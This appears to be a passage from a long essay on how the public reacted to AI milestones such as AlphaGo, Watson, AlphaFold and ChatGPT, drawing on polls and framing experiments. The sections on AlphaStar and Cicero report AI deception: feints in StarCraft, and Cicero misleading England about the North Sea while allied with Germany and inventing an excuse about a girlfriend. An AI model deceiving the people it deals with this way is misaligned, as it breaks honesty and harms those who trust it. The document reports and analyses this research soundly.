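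The government's reaction was also ambiguous. Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced an investment of about $860 million in the Korean AI industry by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her calling the country "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI before it was too late. An economist at Hanyang University told the NZ Herald that the government had paid little attention to AI before the match, but that investing in it had since become a popular catchphrase there. This reaction looks much more like fear of falling behind other countries than fear of AI.

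*Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles* (2017) examined 525 articles published from January 2016 to June 2017 in two Korean national newspapers, *Chosun Ilbo* and *Hankyoreh*. The difficult issues it identifies are disappearing jobs, errors and misuse of AI, and how schools should prepare people for the future. These are general concerns about AI rather than existential ones.

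Even with these limits, South Korea's reaction is a serious problem for the idea that people stay calm about narrow machines. AlphaGo was as narrow in Seoul as in London, so if narrowness were enough to prevent alarm, Koreans should have stayed calm too.

The idea could still hold if concern depends on how narrow a feat looks to the people watching, though Chinese coverage of AlphaGo counts against this. Far more Koreans play Go or know someone who does, so they were better placed to see that AlphaGo's play could not easily be reduced to arithmetic. Gizmodo reported that the program's apparent intuition and creativity bothered people most, which fits this explanation. But many people in China know Go equally well, and Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as no threat.

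A simpler explanation is that Koreans had just watched a machine defeat a national hero, in their own capital, over a week. If that's right, the reaction depended less on what AlphaGo could do than on whom it beat. Most people elsewhere had never heard of Lee Sedol before the match.

### AlphaStar and hidden information

In chess and Go, players take turns and can see the whole board. In StarCraft II, a science fiction war game played on computers, both players gather resources, build armies and attack at the same time. They can see only the parts of the map near their own forces, so they have to send scouts and guess what the other side is preparing. A decision about what to build may not bring any benefit until many minutes later.

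DeepMind's program AlphaStar learned StarCraft II first by imitating human players and then by playing in a league of AI opponents. Some of those opponents trained mainly to exploit weaknesses in the others, which kept the main programs from settling on a strategy that only worked against copies of themselves. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had won ten games against two professional players, although one of them beat a newer version in a live game. In October, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official European server.

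People quickly dismissed AlphaStar's wins as mere calculation too. After the January games, many StarCraft players objected that the program had beaten the professionals by controlling its units with inhuman speed and precision, rather than by outthinking them. For the later tests, DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act and had it view the map through a camera, as people do. These changes answered much of the objection, but by then AlphaStar was getting far less attention than AlphaGo had.

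AlphaStar arguably gave more cause for concern than AlphaGo, since it had to act quickly on incomplete information, as soldiers and financial traders do. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI Deception*, also point out that it learned to feint, sending forces towards one place to draw the opponent there and then attacking somewhere else. DeepMind had not told AlphaStar to mislead anyone, but had rewarded it for winning, and misleading the opponent helped it win.

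There is no sign that AlphaStar troubled the wider public. Answers to Gallup's question about losing one's job to technology were much the same in 2019 as in 2017, but there was little reason to expect a war game to change them. People may have been unconcerned because AlphaStar's skill was narrow, or because they hadn't heard of it, which was probably true of most people who don't play StarCraft.

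### Cicero and its promises

Cicero is the hardest case to explain by saying that people dismiss wins at games as calculation, because it won at Diplomacy partly by talking. In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private before each move, and then everyone's orders take effect at once. No power is strong enough to win alone early on, so players need allies, but nothing forces anyone to keep a promise.

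Meta's paper in *Science*, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), explains how Cicero decided what to say. It first predicted each player's likely moves from the board and the conversations so far. A planning program then used those predictions to look for a good move for Cicero and for moves to encourage its partners to make. A language model trained on tens of thousands of online games wrote messages to fit these plans. Other programs filtered out messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

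Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, and its average score was more than double that of its human opponents. The other players did not know they were negotiating with a machine. One voiced a suspicion after a game, but the league still did not identify Cicero as an AI.

A machine that wins people's trust and uses it to beat them is close to what some researchers fear from advanced AI. Meta said that Cicero was largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to, and its design partly supported this claim. Cicero's messages about its own moves were supposed to match what it was planning when it sent them. But it kept revising its plans as negotiations went on, so it could promise a player support, find a better move a minute later and attack that player, even though the promise had matched its plan when it was sent.

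Park and colleagues reviewed records of the games and rejected Meta's description. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea at England's expense. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. A change of plan doesn't easily explain this, because the agreement with Germany came first. In another game, Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

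The girlfriend message is funny and obviously false, but it probably reveals little about strategy. The language model learned from messages people wrote, and people say this kind of thing when they have been away from a game. The North Sea messages are more worrying because they helped Cicero in its bargaining. They show that a company can design a system to tell the truth about its plans and still get one that misleads people.

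Later research makes Cicero look less formidable as a manipulator. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen new games between Cicero and human players. Cicero kept winning, mostly through good strategy, but it was worse than people at deception and persuasion. Someone could reasonably call it a strong board game program with modest conversational ability.

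### Why Cicero caused so little worry

Some news coverage did portray Cicero as worrying. On 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, *The Washington Post* ran a story headlined "Meta's new AI is skilled at a ruthless, power-seeking game".

Pew's poll in mid-December, three weeks after Meta announced Cicero, found concern about AI almost unchanged. If Cicero had caused a large increase in worry, the poll would have shown it despite ChatGPT's arrival, unless ChatGPT had reduced worry by a similar amount. ChatGPT may well have kept Cicero from getting more coverage later.

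Cicero's narrowness could explain the December result. It could negotiate over Belgium in a game of Diplomacy but was no use outside the game, and people who read about it may have seen it as another game-playing machine like Deep Blue. When the findings about deception attracted renewed attention in 2024, Meta made a similar argument, saying that the models had been trained solely to play Diplomacy and that it had no plans to use them in its products.

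But most people never had the chance to dismiss Cicero, because they hadn't heard of it. Half the country had heard of Deep Blue and many millions watched AlphaGo, while Cicero played against 82 people, none of whom knew at the time that it was an AI. Meta released the code, but there was no website where the public could negotiate with Cicero. With so little exposure, Cicero probably would not have raised public concern even if everyone who heard about it had found it terrifying.

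The attention to Cicero's deceptions in 2024 was a fairer test of whether the public would be alarmed if more people knew what it did. By then many people had used a chatbot, and a story about a machine that lies to its allies needed little explanation. Pew's measure of concern still stayed close to its 2023 level. One story among hundreds about AI that year might not have changed it anyway, but the result does not support the idea that wider knowledge of Cicero would have caused alarm.

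## Watson on Jeopardy! and the effect of news framing

Very few people encountered Cicero, but Watson played on national television in February 2011 and gave *Jeopardy!* its highest ratings in several years. Watson was also harder than Deep Blue to dismiss as a calculator. Lillian Lee, who studies language processing at Cornell, argued in Communications of the ACM's *Weighing Watson's Impact* that the old complaint about brute force didn't apply to Watson, because it had to work out how to weigh many kinds of evidence.

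The way journalists covered Watson may explain why the public stayed calm, if it did. Most people learn about new AI systems from the news, and a news story can't cover everything. A reporter might write about Watson as a threat to office jobs, a funny quiz contestant or a future help to doctors. Readers worry about whatever the reporter emphasizes, or don't worry at all. On this view, Watson could have raised existential concern if reporters had written mainly about machines escaping human control.

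### How Watson chose an answer

IBM recorded the match in January 2011 at its research laboratory in Yorktown, New York. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls sitting in the audience with company executives, major clients and his team.

Watson first analysed each clue to determine what kind of answer it required. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a clue about the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States then had no diplomatic relations (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea). A program has to identify the four countries before it can compare them.

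Watson then generated about 200 possible answers, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, and used quick tests to discard the weakest. It searched its stored text for evidence on the rest, and over 100 scoring methods rated that evidence. Watson combined the ratings into an estimate of the chance that each answer was right. It had learned from thousands of old clues with known answers how much weight to give each rating.

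A wrong answer costs money on *Jeopardy!*, so Watson buzzed only when its confidence in an answer passed a threshold. A threshold helps only if the confidence scores are reliable. Suppose a system would get 40 clues right if it answered all 100. With perfect confidence scores, it could answer only the 50 clues with the highest scores and get 40 of them right, or 80%. With meaningless scores, it would get only about 20 of the 50 right. Watson had around three seconds per clue to estimate its confidence.

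### Jobs, jokes and hospitals

Ford (2011) published *Will IBM's Watson put your job in jeopardy?* in *Fortune* on 15 February, before the last episode aired. He told readers that they might have reason to be concerned, and he expected programs like Watson to spread to customer service, legal research and medical diagnosis.

Ford agreed with the sceptics that Watson was not a "true thinking machine", and thought that human-like AI was at least decades away. But he pointed out that nearly all jobs are specialised, so a specialised machine could still replace the people who do them.

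Crisis Magazine's *The Humans Are Dead* quotes Ken Jennings, one of the two champions Watson beat, who wrote that he and Brad Rutter were the first knowledge workers "put out of work" by the new machines and that he was sure they wouldn't be the last.

On the show, Jennings joked about his defeat by writing under his final answer that he, for one, welcomed "our new computer overlords". PBS called the line a blend of "wit and doom" and described Watson as "IBM's Frankenstein of trivia". In *My puny human brain*, Jennings also joked that he had pictured himself defending humanity against the kind of machines that run amok in Hollywood films. The idea that AI might destroy us did appear in the coverage, but these writers treated it as a joke.

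IBM wanted to talk about medicine, and was already working with Nuance Communications on a version of Watson that would help doctors and nurses find information in textbooks, past cases and journals. This gave reporters an obvious benefit to write about, as AlphaFold did nine years later. But medical diagnosis was also on Ford's list of work that Watson might take over, so reporters could present the same plan as hopeful or worrying.

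IBM had influenced the framing before any journalist wrote about the match. It gave Watson a friendly voice with a machine-like overtone and an avatar without eyes, nose or mouth, according to a passage by the writer Stephen Baker in Brain Pickings (2011). MediaCommons' *Daily Double-Take* contrasts Watson's appearance on the show with Deep Blue's match, which looked like a duel. Watson came across more like a gifted child whose mistakes were funny. If this presentation kept people calm, IBM was at least as responsible as the press.

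The framing may not have kept everyone calm. CRN's *Are People Afraid Of IBM's Watson?* (2015) paraphrases Robert Picciano, a senior IBM executive, as saying that many viewers had been afraid of Watson's computing power. In the part it quotes directly, he calls the response "incredibly positive" and adds that people love to bring up the Terminator and Skynet, the murderous machines of the *Terminator* films. IBM was selling Watson at the time, so Picciano had little reason to invent frightened viewers, but he gave no figures. There is no 2011 poll to check his remark against, so it shows only that some people thought of killer robots even though IBM had presented Watson as a friendly quiz contestant.

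### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Newspaper coverage is easier to study than viewers' feelings. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism on five-point scales, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. An article counted as optimistic if its average optimism rating was above the midpoint and pessimistic if it was below.

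Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. A smaller study, Obozintsev's 2018 master's thesis *From Skynet to Siri*, found a similar balance in 64 stories published between 2007 and 2017. More than half came from *The New York Times*, and the rest from *The Washington Post*, *USA Today* and CNN. Forty-three presented AI as a source of social progress, and 21 as a Pandora's box, a technology that might get out of control and lead to disaster.

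Americans were much more pessimistic about AI than the newspaper coverage was. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, those who expected AI to do more harm than good outnumbered those who expected the opposite by nearly four to one. Most Americans don't read *The New York Times*, and optimism about the technology's progress isn't quite the same as expecting it to do good. Still, if people simply adopted the tone of the coverage, the ratio should have been closer to the reverse.

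Specific worries changed in ways that the overall balance of optimism doesn't show. The share of AI articles that mentioned people losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. Worry about jobs also rose sharply in the later years, while hopeful remarks about AI and work became rarer. This is what one would expect if Ford's way of writing about Watson had caught on.

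Coverage of AI began to climb in late 2009, more than a year before Watson's match, so Watson probably didn't start the trend. Fast and Horvitz are unsure what did, but they note that the rise followed new successes with neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting where AI researchers had discussed the risks of their work.

The data are also too sparse to isolate the effect of one week in 2011. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in three decades, or fewer than eight a year. Some are probably mistakes, since a paragraph counted if even one worker ticked it. When the researchers checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about one in five labels was wrong. Requiring two workers' ticks removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases.

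Fast and Horvitz treat the newspaper as a proxy for public opinion. They tested this assumption by training a program on the labelled paragraphs and running it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where talk of losing control of AI followed a similar trend. However, Reddit users may simply have been discussing the news, and they were hardly typical of the public.

### Experiments with hopeful and alarming frames

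A newspaper might write more about danger because its readers are already worried, so researchers have to randomly assign articles to readers to find out whether framing itself changes opinion.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a framing experiment conducted in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group then read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read one saying that AI brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

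Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants such as Alexa, friendly-looking robots, or menacing film machines, including a Terminator. The researchers then asked participants whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it, and banning it, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

| What people read | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress sentence | 2.59 |
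| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither sentence | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box sentence | 2.41 |

The only statistically significant difference was between people who read the hopeful sentence and people who read the alarming one. Neither group differed clearly from people who read no such sentence. The gap between the hopeful and alarming groups was about a sixth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary. If you picked one person at random from each, the one who read the hopeful sentence would be the more supportive about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences made no difference.

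The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they seemed to strengthen the effect of a sentence that matched them. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful sentence beside pictures of Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the alarming sentence beside pictures of the film machines.

That half-point gap probably exaggerates the effect. The experiment had 16 combinations of text and picture, with about 120 people in each. With groups that small, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest. The statistical test suggests that the combination did have some effect.

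Obozintsev had run a similar experiment with 176 students in March 2018, using a longer text and asking directly about worry. She edited a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. One version described better medical treatment. Another warned that insurers might charge people more if they seemed depressed, and that employers might reprimand bored staff. The remaining students read either both sets of claims or neither.

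Students who read the warnings were no more worried or afraid than the others. They also answered similarly when asked whether AI could threaten the existence of the human race. The only significant result was that students who read both sides felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev ran about three dozen tests, and chance alone would make one or two of them significant at the usual threshold, so this result may be a false positive.

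The lack of an effect on worry is weak evidence too. With so few students, a frame would have needed to shift answers by about 0.3 standard deviations to be detected, nearly twice the effect that Bingaman and colleagues later found. The warnings were also mild and had little to do with human extinction.

Obozintsev offers another explanation, which is that an article about the dangers of AI may not have added much to what the students already believed. She asked them what came to mind when they heard about AI, and most mentioned a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. Several named the *Terminator* films.

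### Dutch newspapers and ChatGPT

The most serious evidence against the framing explanation comes from the Netherlands. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) looked for a moral panic, a burst of hostile public alarm that exaggerates a threat. They followed the same people through 2023 and compared their opinions with what their newspapers printed.

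Their analysis covers four waves of a survey, in which the number of participants fell from 1,212 in January and February to 750 by September and October. The researchers collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers and news sites, and a computer model classified each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, negative or neutral. To estimate what a person had seen, the researchers multiplied how often that person used each outlet by the number of articles it had published in the previous four weeks, and then took the articles' tone into account.

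Coverage helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among those who hadn't heard of it, the study's model predicted that 54% of people with high exposure to coverage would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. This shows that the exposure measure worked, at least roughly, so the study would have had a good chance of detecting an effect on opinions as large as the effect on awareness.

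The study found that people whose news outlets wrote more negatively about ChatGPT did not come to expect worse effects on society, after controlling for their earlier answers. Coverage also did not affect how large people thought ChatGPT's impact would be.

There was no clear sign of a panic either. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average was 3.58 at the start of the year and 3.59 in the autumn. It fell to 3.32 in March and April, around the time of GPT-4's release. The dip may have been a brief scare, but only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the question, so it could also have come from the many people who had just learned about it.

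The Dutch result doesn't contradict the rise in concern that Pew recorded in the United States that year, because the Dutch survey asked about ChatGPT and Pew asked about AI in general. Americans' opinion of text-generating AI didn't get worse in early 2023 either.

Dubèl and colleagues point out a more basic limit to their study. Because no panic occurred, they couldn't test whether newspapers help cause one. The overall tone of the coverage hardly changed during the year, and if anything the share of negative sentences fell.

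### How both results can be right

In a framing experiment, one person reads only good news about AI and another reads only bad news, but real newspapers print both. When Bingaman and colleagues showed people both a positive and a negative sentence about AI, average support was within 0.05 points of the average among people who had read neither. People who read both hopeful and worrying articles may therefore keep much the same opinion.

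Suppose 60% of the articles one person reads about AI are alarming, compared with 40% for another person. This difference is a fifth of the contrast in the experiment, so if the effect shrinks in proportion, their opinions should differ by about 0.03 standard deviations. The Dutch estimates had margins of error at least twice that large, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect of this size.

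The studies also differed in timing. Bingaman and colleagues measured opinion moments after people read a sentence and did not test whether the effect lasted. The Dutch survey covered articles from the previous four weeks, so a small effect could have faded by the time people were surveyed.

The Dutch study compared people who had seen different coverage, so it would probably have missed a framing effect that reached everyone, even a large one. If every outlet runs the same frightening story, and people who don't read newspapers hear about it from friends or television, everyone may become more worried, and heavy and light readers would differ very little. A repeated poll of the whole public could show the change, but would not reveal whether the coverage or the event itself had caused it.

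Even so, framing could explain the whole 2023 rise in concern only if its effect were much larger than in the American experiment. If everyone had first read only the hopeful sentence and then only the alarming one, and concern responded to framing about as much as support did, the share of people more concerned than excited would have risen from Pew's 38% to about 45%. It actually reached 52%, so a complete reversal of the news would account for only about half of the rise. Months of repetition might have a stronger effect than one sentence, but nobody has tested that.

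The same reasoning makes framing a weaker explanation for public calm about Watson. If the coverage that February had carried warnings instead of jokes and medical promises, some viewers might have worried more. But the effect would probably have been modest, and unless the warnings continued, it could easily have faded before Monmouth's 2015 poll.

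## AlphaFold and the pull of an obvious benefit

IBM had to persuade people that Watson, a system built to play a quiz show, might one day help doctors. DeepMind had an easier task with AlphaFold 2, because working out the shapes of proteins was already part of medical research. If people judge a technology safe when they can see its benefits, AlphaFold should be the clearest example.

### What AlphaFold 2 could do

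A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. What the protein does in the body depends on that shape. Biologists can find the order of the amino acids fairly easily, but measuring the shape of a single protein takes expensive equipment and sometimes years of work. Christian Anfinsen won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for showing that the order should be enough to determine the shape, but for decades nobody could reliably calculate the shape from the order.

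Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods for predicting protein shapes every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers hand out the amino acid sequences of about 100 proteins whose shapes are not yet public. Teams send in predictions, and independent scientists compare them with laboratory measurements without knowing who made which. AlphaFold 2 entered the 2020 contest as "group 427". Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, told *Nature* that most people had guessed the group's identity from its accuracy.

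The contest's main score, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted shape over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids that are within 1 ångström of the right place (a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom). It does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and takes the average:

$$GDT = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

A prediction with 78%, 92%, 98% and 100% of its amino acids within the four distances would score 92. Dynamically Typed, a newsletter about AI, gives AlphaFold 2's median score as 92.4. On moderately difficult proteins, AlphaFold 2 scored around 90, while the best of the other teams typically scored 75.

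Above a score of 90, the remaining differences between a predicted structure and the one measured in the laboratory are about as large as the small errors in the measurement itself, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). AlphaFold 2 passed 90 on about two thirds of the proteins. It did worse on proteins that change shape when they bind to others, but it was already useful. Lupas's laboratory had tried for ten years to work out the structure of one bacterial protein, and did so within half an hour of getting AlphaFold's prediction.

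DeepMind opened a free online database of predicted protein shapes in 2021 and expanded it a year later to cover nearly all known proteins. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold project, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Public concern about AI, as measured by Pew, stayed close to its 2023 level after the prize.

### A story about medicine

The contest's organisers presented the result as medical news. They mentioned cancer, dementia and COVID-19 in the first paragraph of their press release, which came out on 30 November 2020, when much of the world was waiting for a vaccine.

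The *Nature* report came out the same day. It cites eight people, two from DeepMind and six scientists who work on proteins. Between them, they expected AlphaFold to help find drugs, design proteins, study evolution and understand the gene variants that cause disease. None mentioned misuse. The nearest thing to a worry came from Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, who suspected that many researchers would leave the field now that its main problem was arguably solved.

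The article mentioned DeepMind's long-term goal of building programs with broad, human-like intelligence, which could have led to a discussion of risk. But it brought up the goal only to explain why Hassabis considered AlphaFold the company's most important work so far.

Dynamically Typed described the features in *Nature* and *The New York Times* as "glowing", and noted that even leaders of rival laboratories had praised the result. Nobody seems to have counted how many articles about AlphaFold mentioned any danger, so it is hard to tell whether the *Nature* report was typical. It may well have been, since reporters checking how well a program predicts protein structures will call people who study proteins.

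If most of the coverage was like this, its framing would explain why readers stayed calm, since nobody had told them about a risk. The benefit would matter only because it gave reporters something else to write about. Psychologists have made the stronger claim that hearing about a benefit makes people see less risk.

### How a benefit can make a risk look smaller

The most useful technologies aren't especially safe. If anything, risk and benefit should go together, since a product that is dangerous and useless will probably be banned. But people usually judge more beneficial things to be less risky. They tend to rate antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes and food additives as the opposite.

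Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that when people liked something, they tended to judge its benefits high and its risks low, and when they disliked it, they did the reverse. Slovic and his colleagues later called this the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people consult one overall feeling instead of weighing risks and benefits separately. But the 1994 results could also mean that people asked about risk were subtracting the benefits first and reporting what was left.

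Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested these explanations against each other in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate 23 activities and technologies, such as surfing, pesticides and nuclear power. Half could take as long as they liked. The others had 5.2 seconds for each rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered. Careful subtraction takes time, so hurrying people should weaken the pattern if subtraction caused it, but strengthen the pattern if people were relying on a feeling.

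The link between seeing more benefit in something and seeing less risk in it was stronger under time pressure. The researchers measured it with a correlation, which would be −1 if students who saw more benefit always saw less risk, and 0 if the two ratings were unrelated. Across the 23 items, the correlation averaged −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. When students had time to think, you could predict almost nothing about how dangerous someone considered pesticides from how useful they considered them.

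The second experiment is closer to the AlphaFold case because it tested the effect of new information. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short passage on either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated everything again.

After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage hadn't mentioned any. Passages that praised a technology's benefits lowered its average risk rating for all three technologies. Passages that played down the benefits had a less consistent effect, and did not raise the perceived risk of nuclear power or food preservatives.

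The effect was far from universal. Half of the time, a passage didn't shift the rating it was about in the intended direction. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and the opposite way in 23%. When the rating a passage was about didn't change, the other rating moved as predicted in only 20% of cases and the opposite way in 15%, so it seems to have followed the first rating rather than drifted.

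A student who had just read one-sided praise of a technology was therefore somewhat more likely to see less risk in it. Something similar may well have happened to people who read about AlphaFold. But the students judged the technology they had read about, whereas polls ask about AI as a whole. Few people who admire a program for biologists will think of it when Pew asks about AI in daily life.

### When researchers pointed out the danger

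Drug companies use AI to search for potential medicines and to avoid poisonous molecules. In March 2022, a team from the firm Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and several research institutes published a short paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about what happened when they had such a program look for poisonous molecules on purpose. The program could design thousands of extremely toxic molecules within hours, according to *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), a podcast featuring two of the researchers.

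The team's program worked differently from AlphaFold, but the paper described a danger that comes directly from the medical benefit. Fabio Urbina, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the work felt "a little surreal" because it was so similar to the company's usual drug discovery work.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to discover drugs. But a few weeks later, von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, dismissed the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons as an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already had enough such weapons.

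There is also a good practical reason to be less alarmed. A molecule on a computer screen is far from being a weapon, since someone would have to make it, handle it without being killed and find a way to use it. AlphaFold is further still from a weapon, because it predicts the shape of a protein whose sequence the user already has. Knowing that shape might help an expert with harmful intentions at some stage, but most of the work would remain. Someone who understands this could reasonably be unafraid of AlphaFold, even without the influence of the affect heuristic.

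The paper is a useful test of whether medical benefits were keeping people calm, because researchers described the danger plainly and journalists reported it. It came out between Pew's polls of November 2021 and December 2022, and concern hardly changed between them. This is only weak evidence against the benefit explanation, because the researchers were mainly addressing their own profession and most Americans probably never heard about the paper.

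### Expecting cures and catastrophe

More recent polls show that people can have great hopes for AI in medicine and still be afraid of it. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults in late October how likely various predictions about AI were to come true eventually.

| Prediction | Very likely | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will help solve complex problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change | 15% | 60% |
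| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 53% |

The share of people who expected AI to help cure cancer and the share who expected it to destroy humanity add up to 113%, so at least 13% must have expected both. The published totals don't show how many people gave both answers, but the overlap could be as high as 53%.

This makes the poll weaker evidence against the affect heuristic than it looks. Many people would expect both cures and catastrophe even if hope had a fairly strong tendency to reduce fear. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 32% would hold both (60% of 53%). If they were as inversely related as the hurried Australian students' ratings, about 23% still would.

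The answers may also exaggerate how firmly people hold either belief. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must have thought both this and AI becoming too advanced for humans to control were likely. The two predictions don't strictly contradict each other, but each makes the other less likely. Many respondents may have been willing to call almost any prediction "somewhat likely", especially as the question seems to have had no "not sure" option.

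Still, the worry isn't just a product of that question. Another October 2025 survey, by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), found that 48.6% of Americans saw AI as very or extremely risky for society. The pattern held in a September 2026 poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), in which most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people and most also expected it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs.

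Answers to another question in the Yahoo/YouGov poll are harder to reconcile with the idea that seeing AI's benefits keeps people from fearing it. Only 10% of people expected AI's overall effect on humanity to be mostly positive, while 47% expected it to be mostly negative. Since 60% thought AI would probably help with problems like cancer, at least half of all Americans expected that help but still didn't think AI would be mostly good for humanity.

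By 2025, however, Americans had heard almost three years of warnings about AI. Someone who read about AlphaFold in 2020 had probably heard far fewer, and a hopeful story may do more to reassure people who don't yet have a particular danger in mind.

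## GPT-3, ChatGPT and the effect of using a system oneself

Few people who read about AlphaFold had a protein structure to predict, so they relied on other people's accounts of what it could do, as the audiences for Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo had. Anyone with a web browser could test ChatGPT on their own work. Perhaps people start to worry about AI only after they have used it.

There is a good argument that using a system oneself is more convincing than reading about it. A teacher who reads that a program can write school essays may suspect that the reporter picked the best of many attempts, or that the program would do badly on the essays she sets. If she types in her own homework question and gets a decent essay back in ten seconds, she can rule out both. She also learns something about her own job, which she wouldn't from a chess match.

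GPT-3 looks like the ideal comparison because it could write fluent English more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and few outsiders could try it.

### What changed after GPT-3

GPT-3 impressed specialists in 2020, largely because OpenAI had improved on its predecessor, GPT-2, by making the model much larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), over 100 times as many as GPT-2, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that OpenAI trained eight versions of different sizes, each on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The larger versions were better at picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

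*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion among experts, who found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from making the model and its training data bigger. Several expected models to keep improving as they grew. Someone worried about advanced AI could have found this trend more alarming than anything GPT-3 wrote.

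Most other people knew GPT-3 only from articles. The most famous was a column in *The Guardian* in September 2020, headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Editors had put it together from several of GPT-3's drafts, so a sceptical reader could point out that they had chosen the best parts.

ChatGPT ran on a newer model of the same kind as GPT-3, and its extra training in conversation made it much easier for beginners to use. A language model without that training tends to continue a request instead of carrying it out. If someone asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, the model may respond with a list of other letters a tenant could write, because many web pages contain such lists. Skilled users of GPT-3 knew to type the opening of the letter themselves or to give some examples first. An office worker who got access in 2020 could easily have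 tried it for ten minutes and been unimpressed.

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021, which made access fairly open for a year before ChatGPT came out. Pew's measure of concern hardly changed between then and December 2022, so letting people sign up was not enough to cause worry. But this is only weak evidence about the effect of use, because OpenAI was offering the service to developers and most people had no reason to look for it.

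Comparing GPT-3 with ChatGPT can't isolate the effect of using a system, since ChatGPT was also more capable and much easier to use. It also came out later, when the pandemic no longer dominated the news.

### Two months of tweets

In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) studied 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries from the day of its public launch to 1 February 2023. A language model labelled each tweet as positive, neutral or negative about ChatGPT. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 87% of the labels were right.

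The researchers also used the language model to infer the occupations of about 494,000 users from their profiles. They then used O*NET, an American database of occupations, to find how much programming, mathematics and writing each job requires.

About half of the tweets were neutral, 31% were positive and 18% were negative. Statisticians, security analysts and programmers were among the first to join in, while writers and editors generally came later. Each extra step on the programming-skill scale raised the rate of joining at any given moment by about 10%, and each extra step on the writing-skill scale lowered it by about 3%.

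People whose jobs require more writing were also less likely to post something positive. On 10 December a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers, editors and art directors responded with a lot of criticism, much of it about ethics and the value of creative work.

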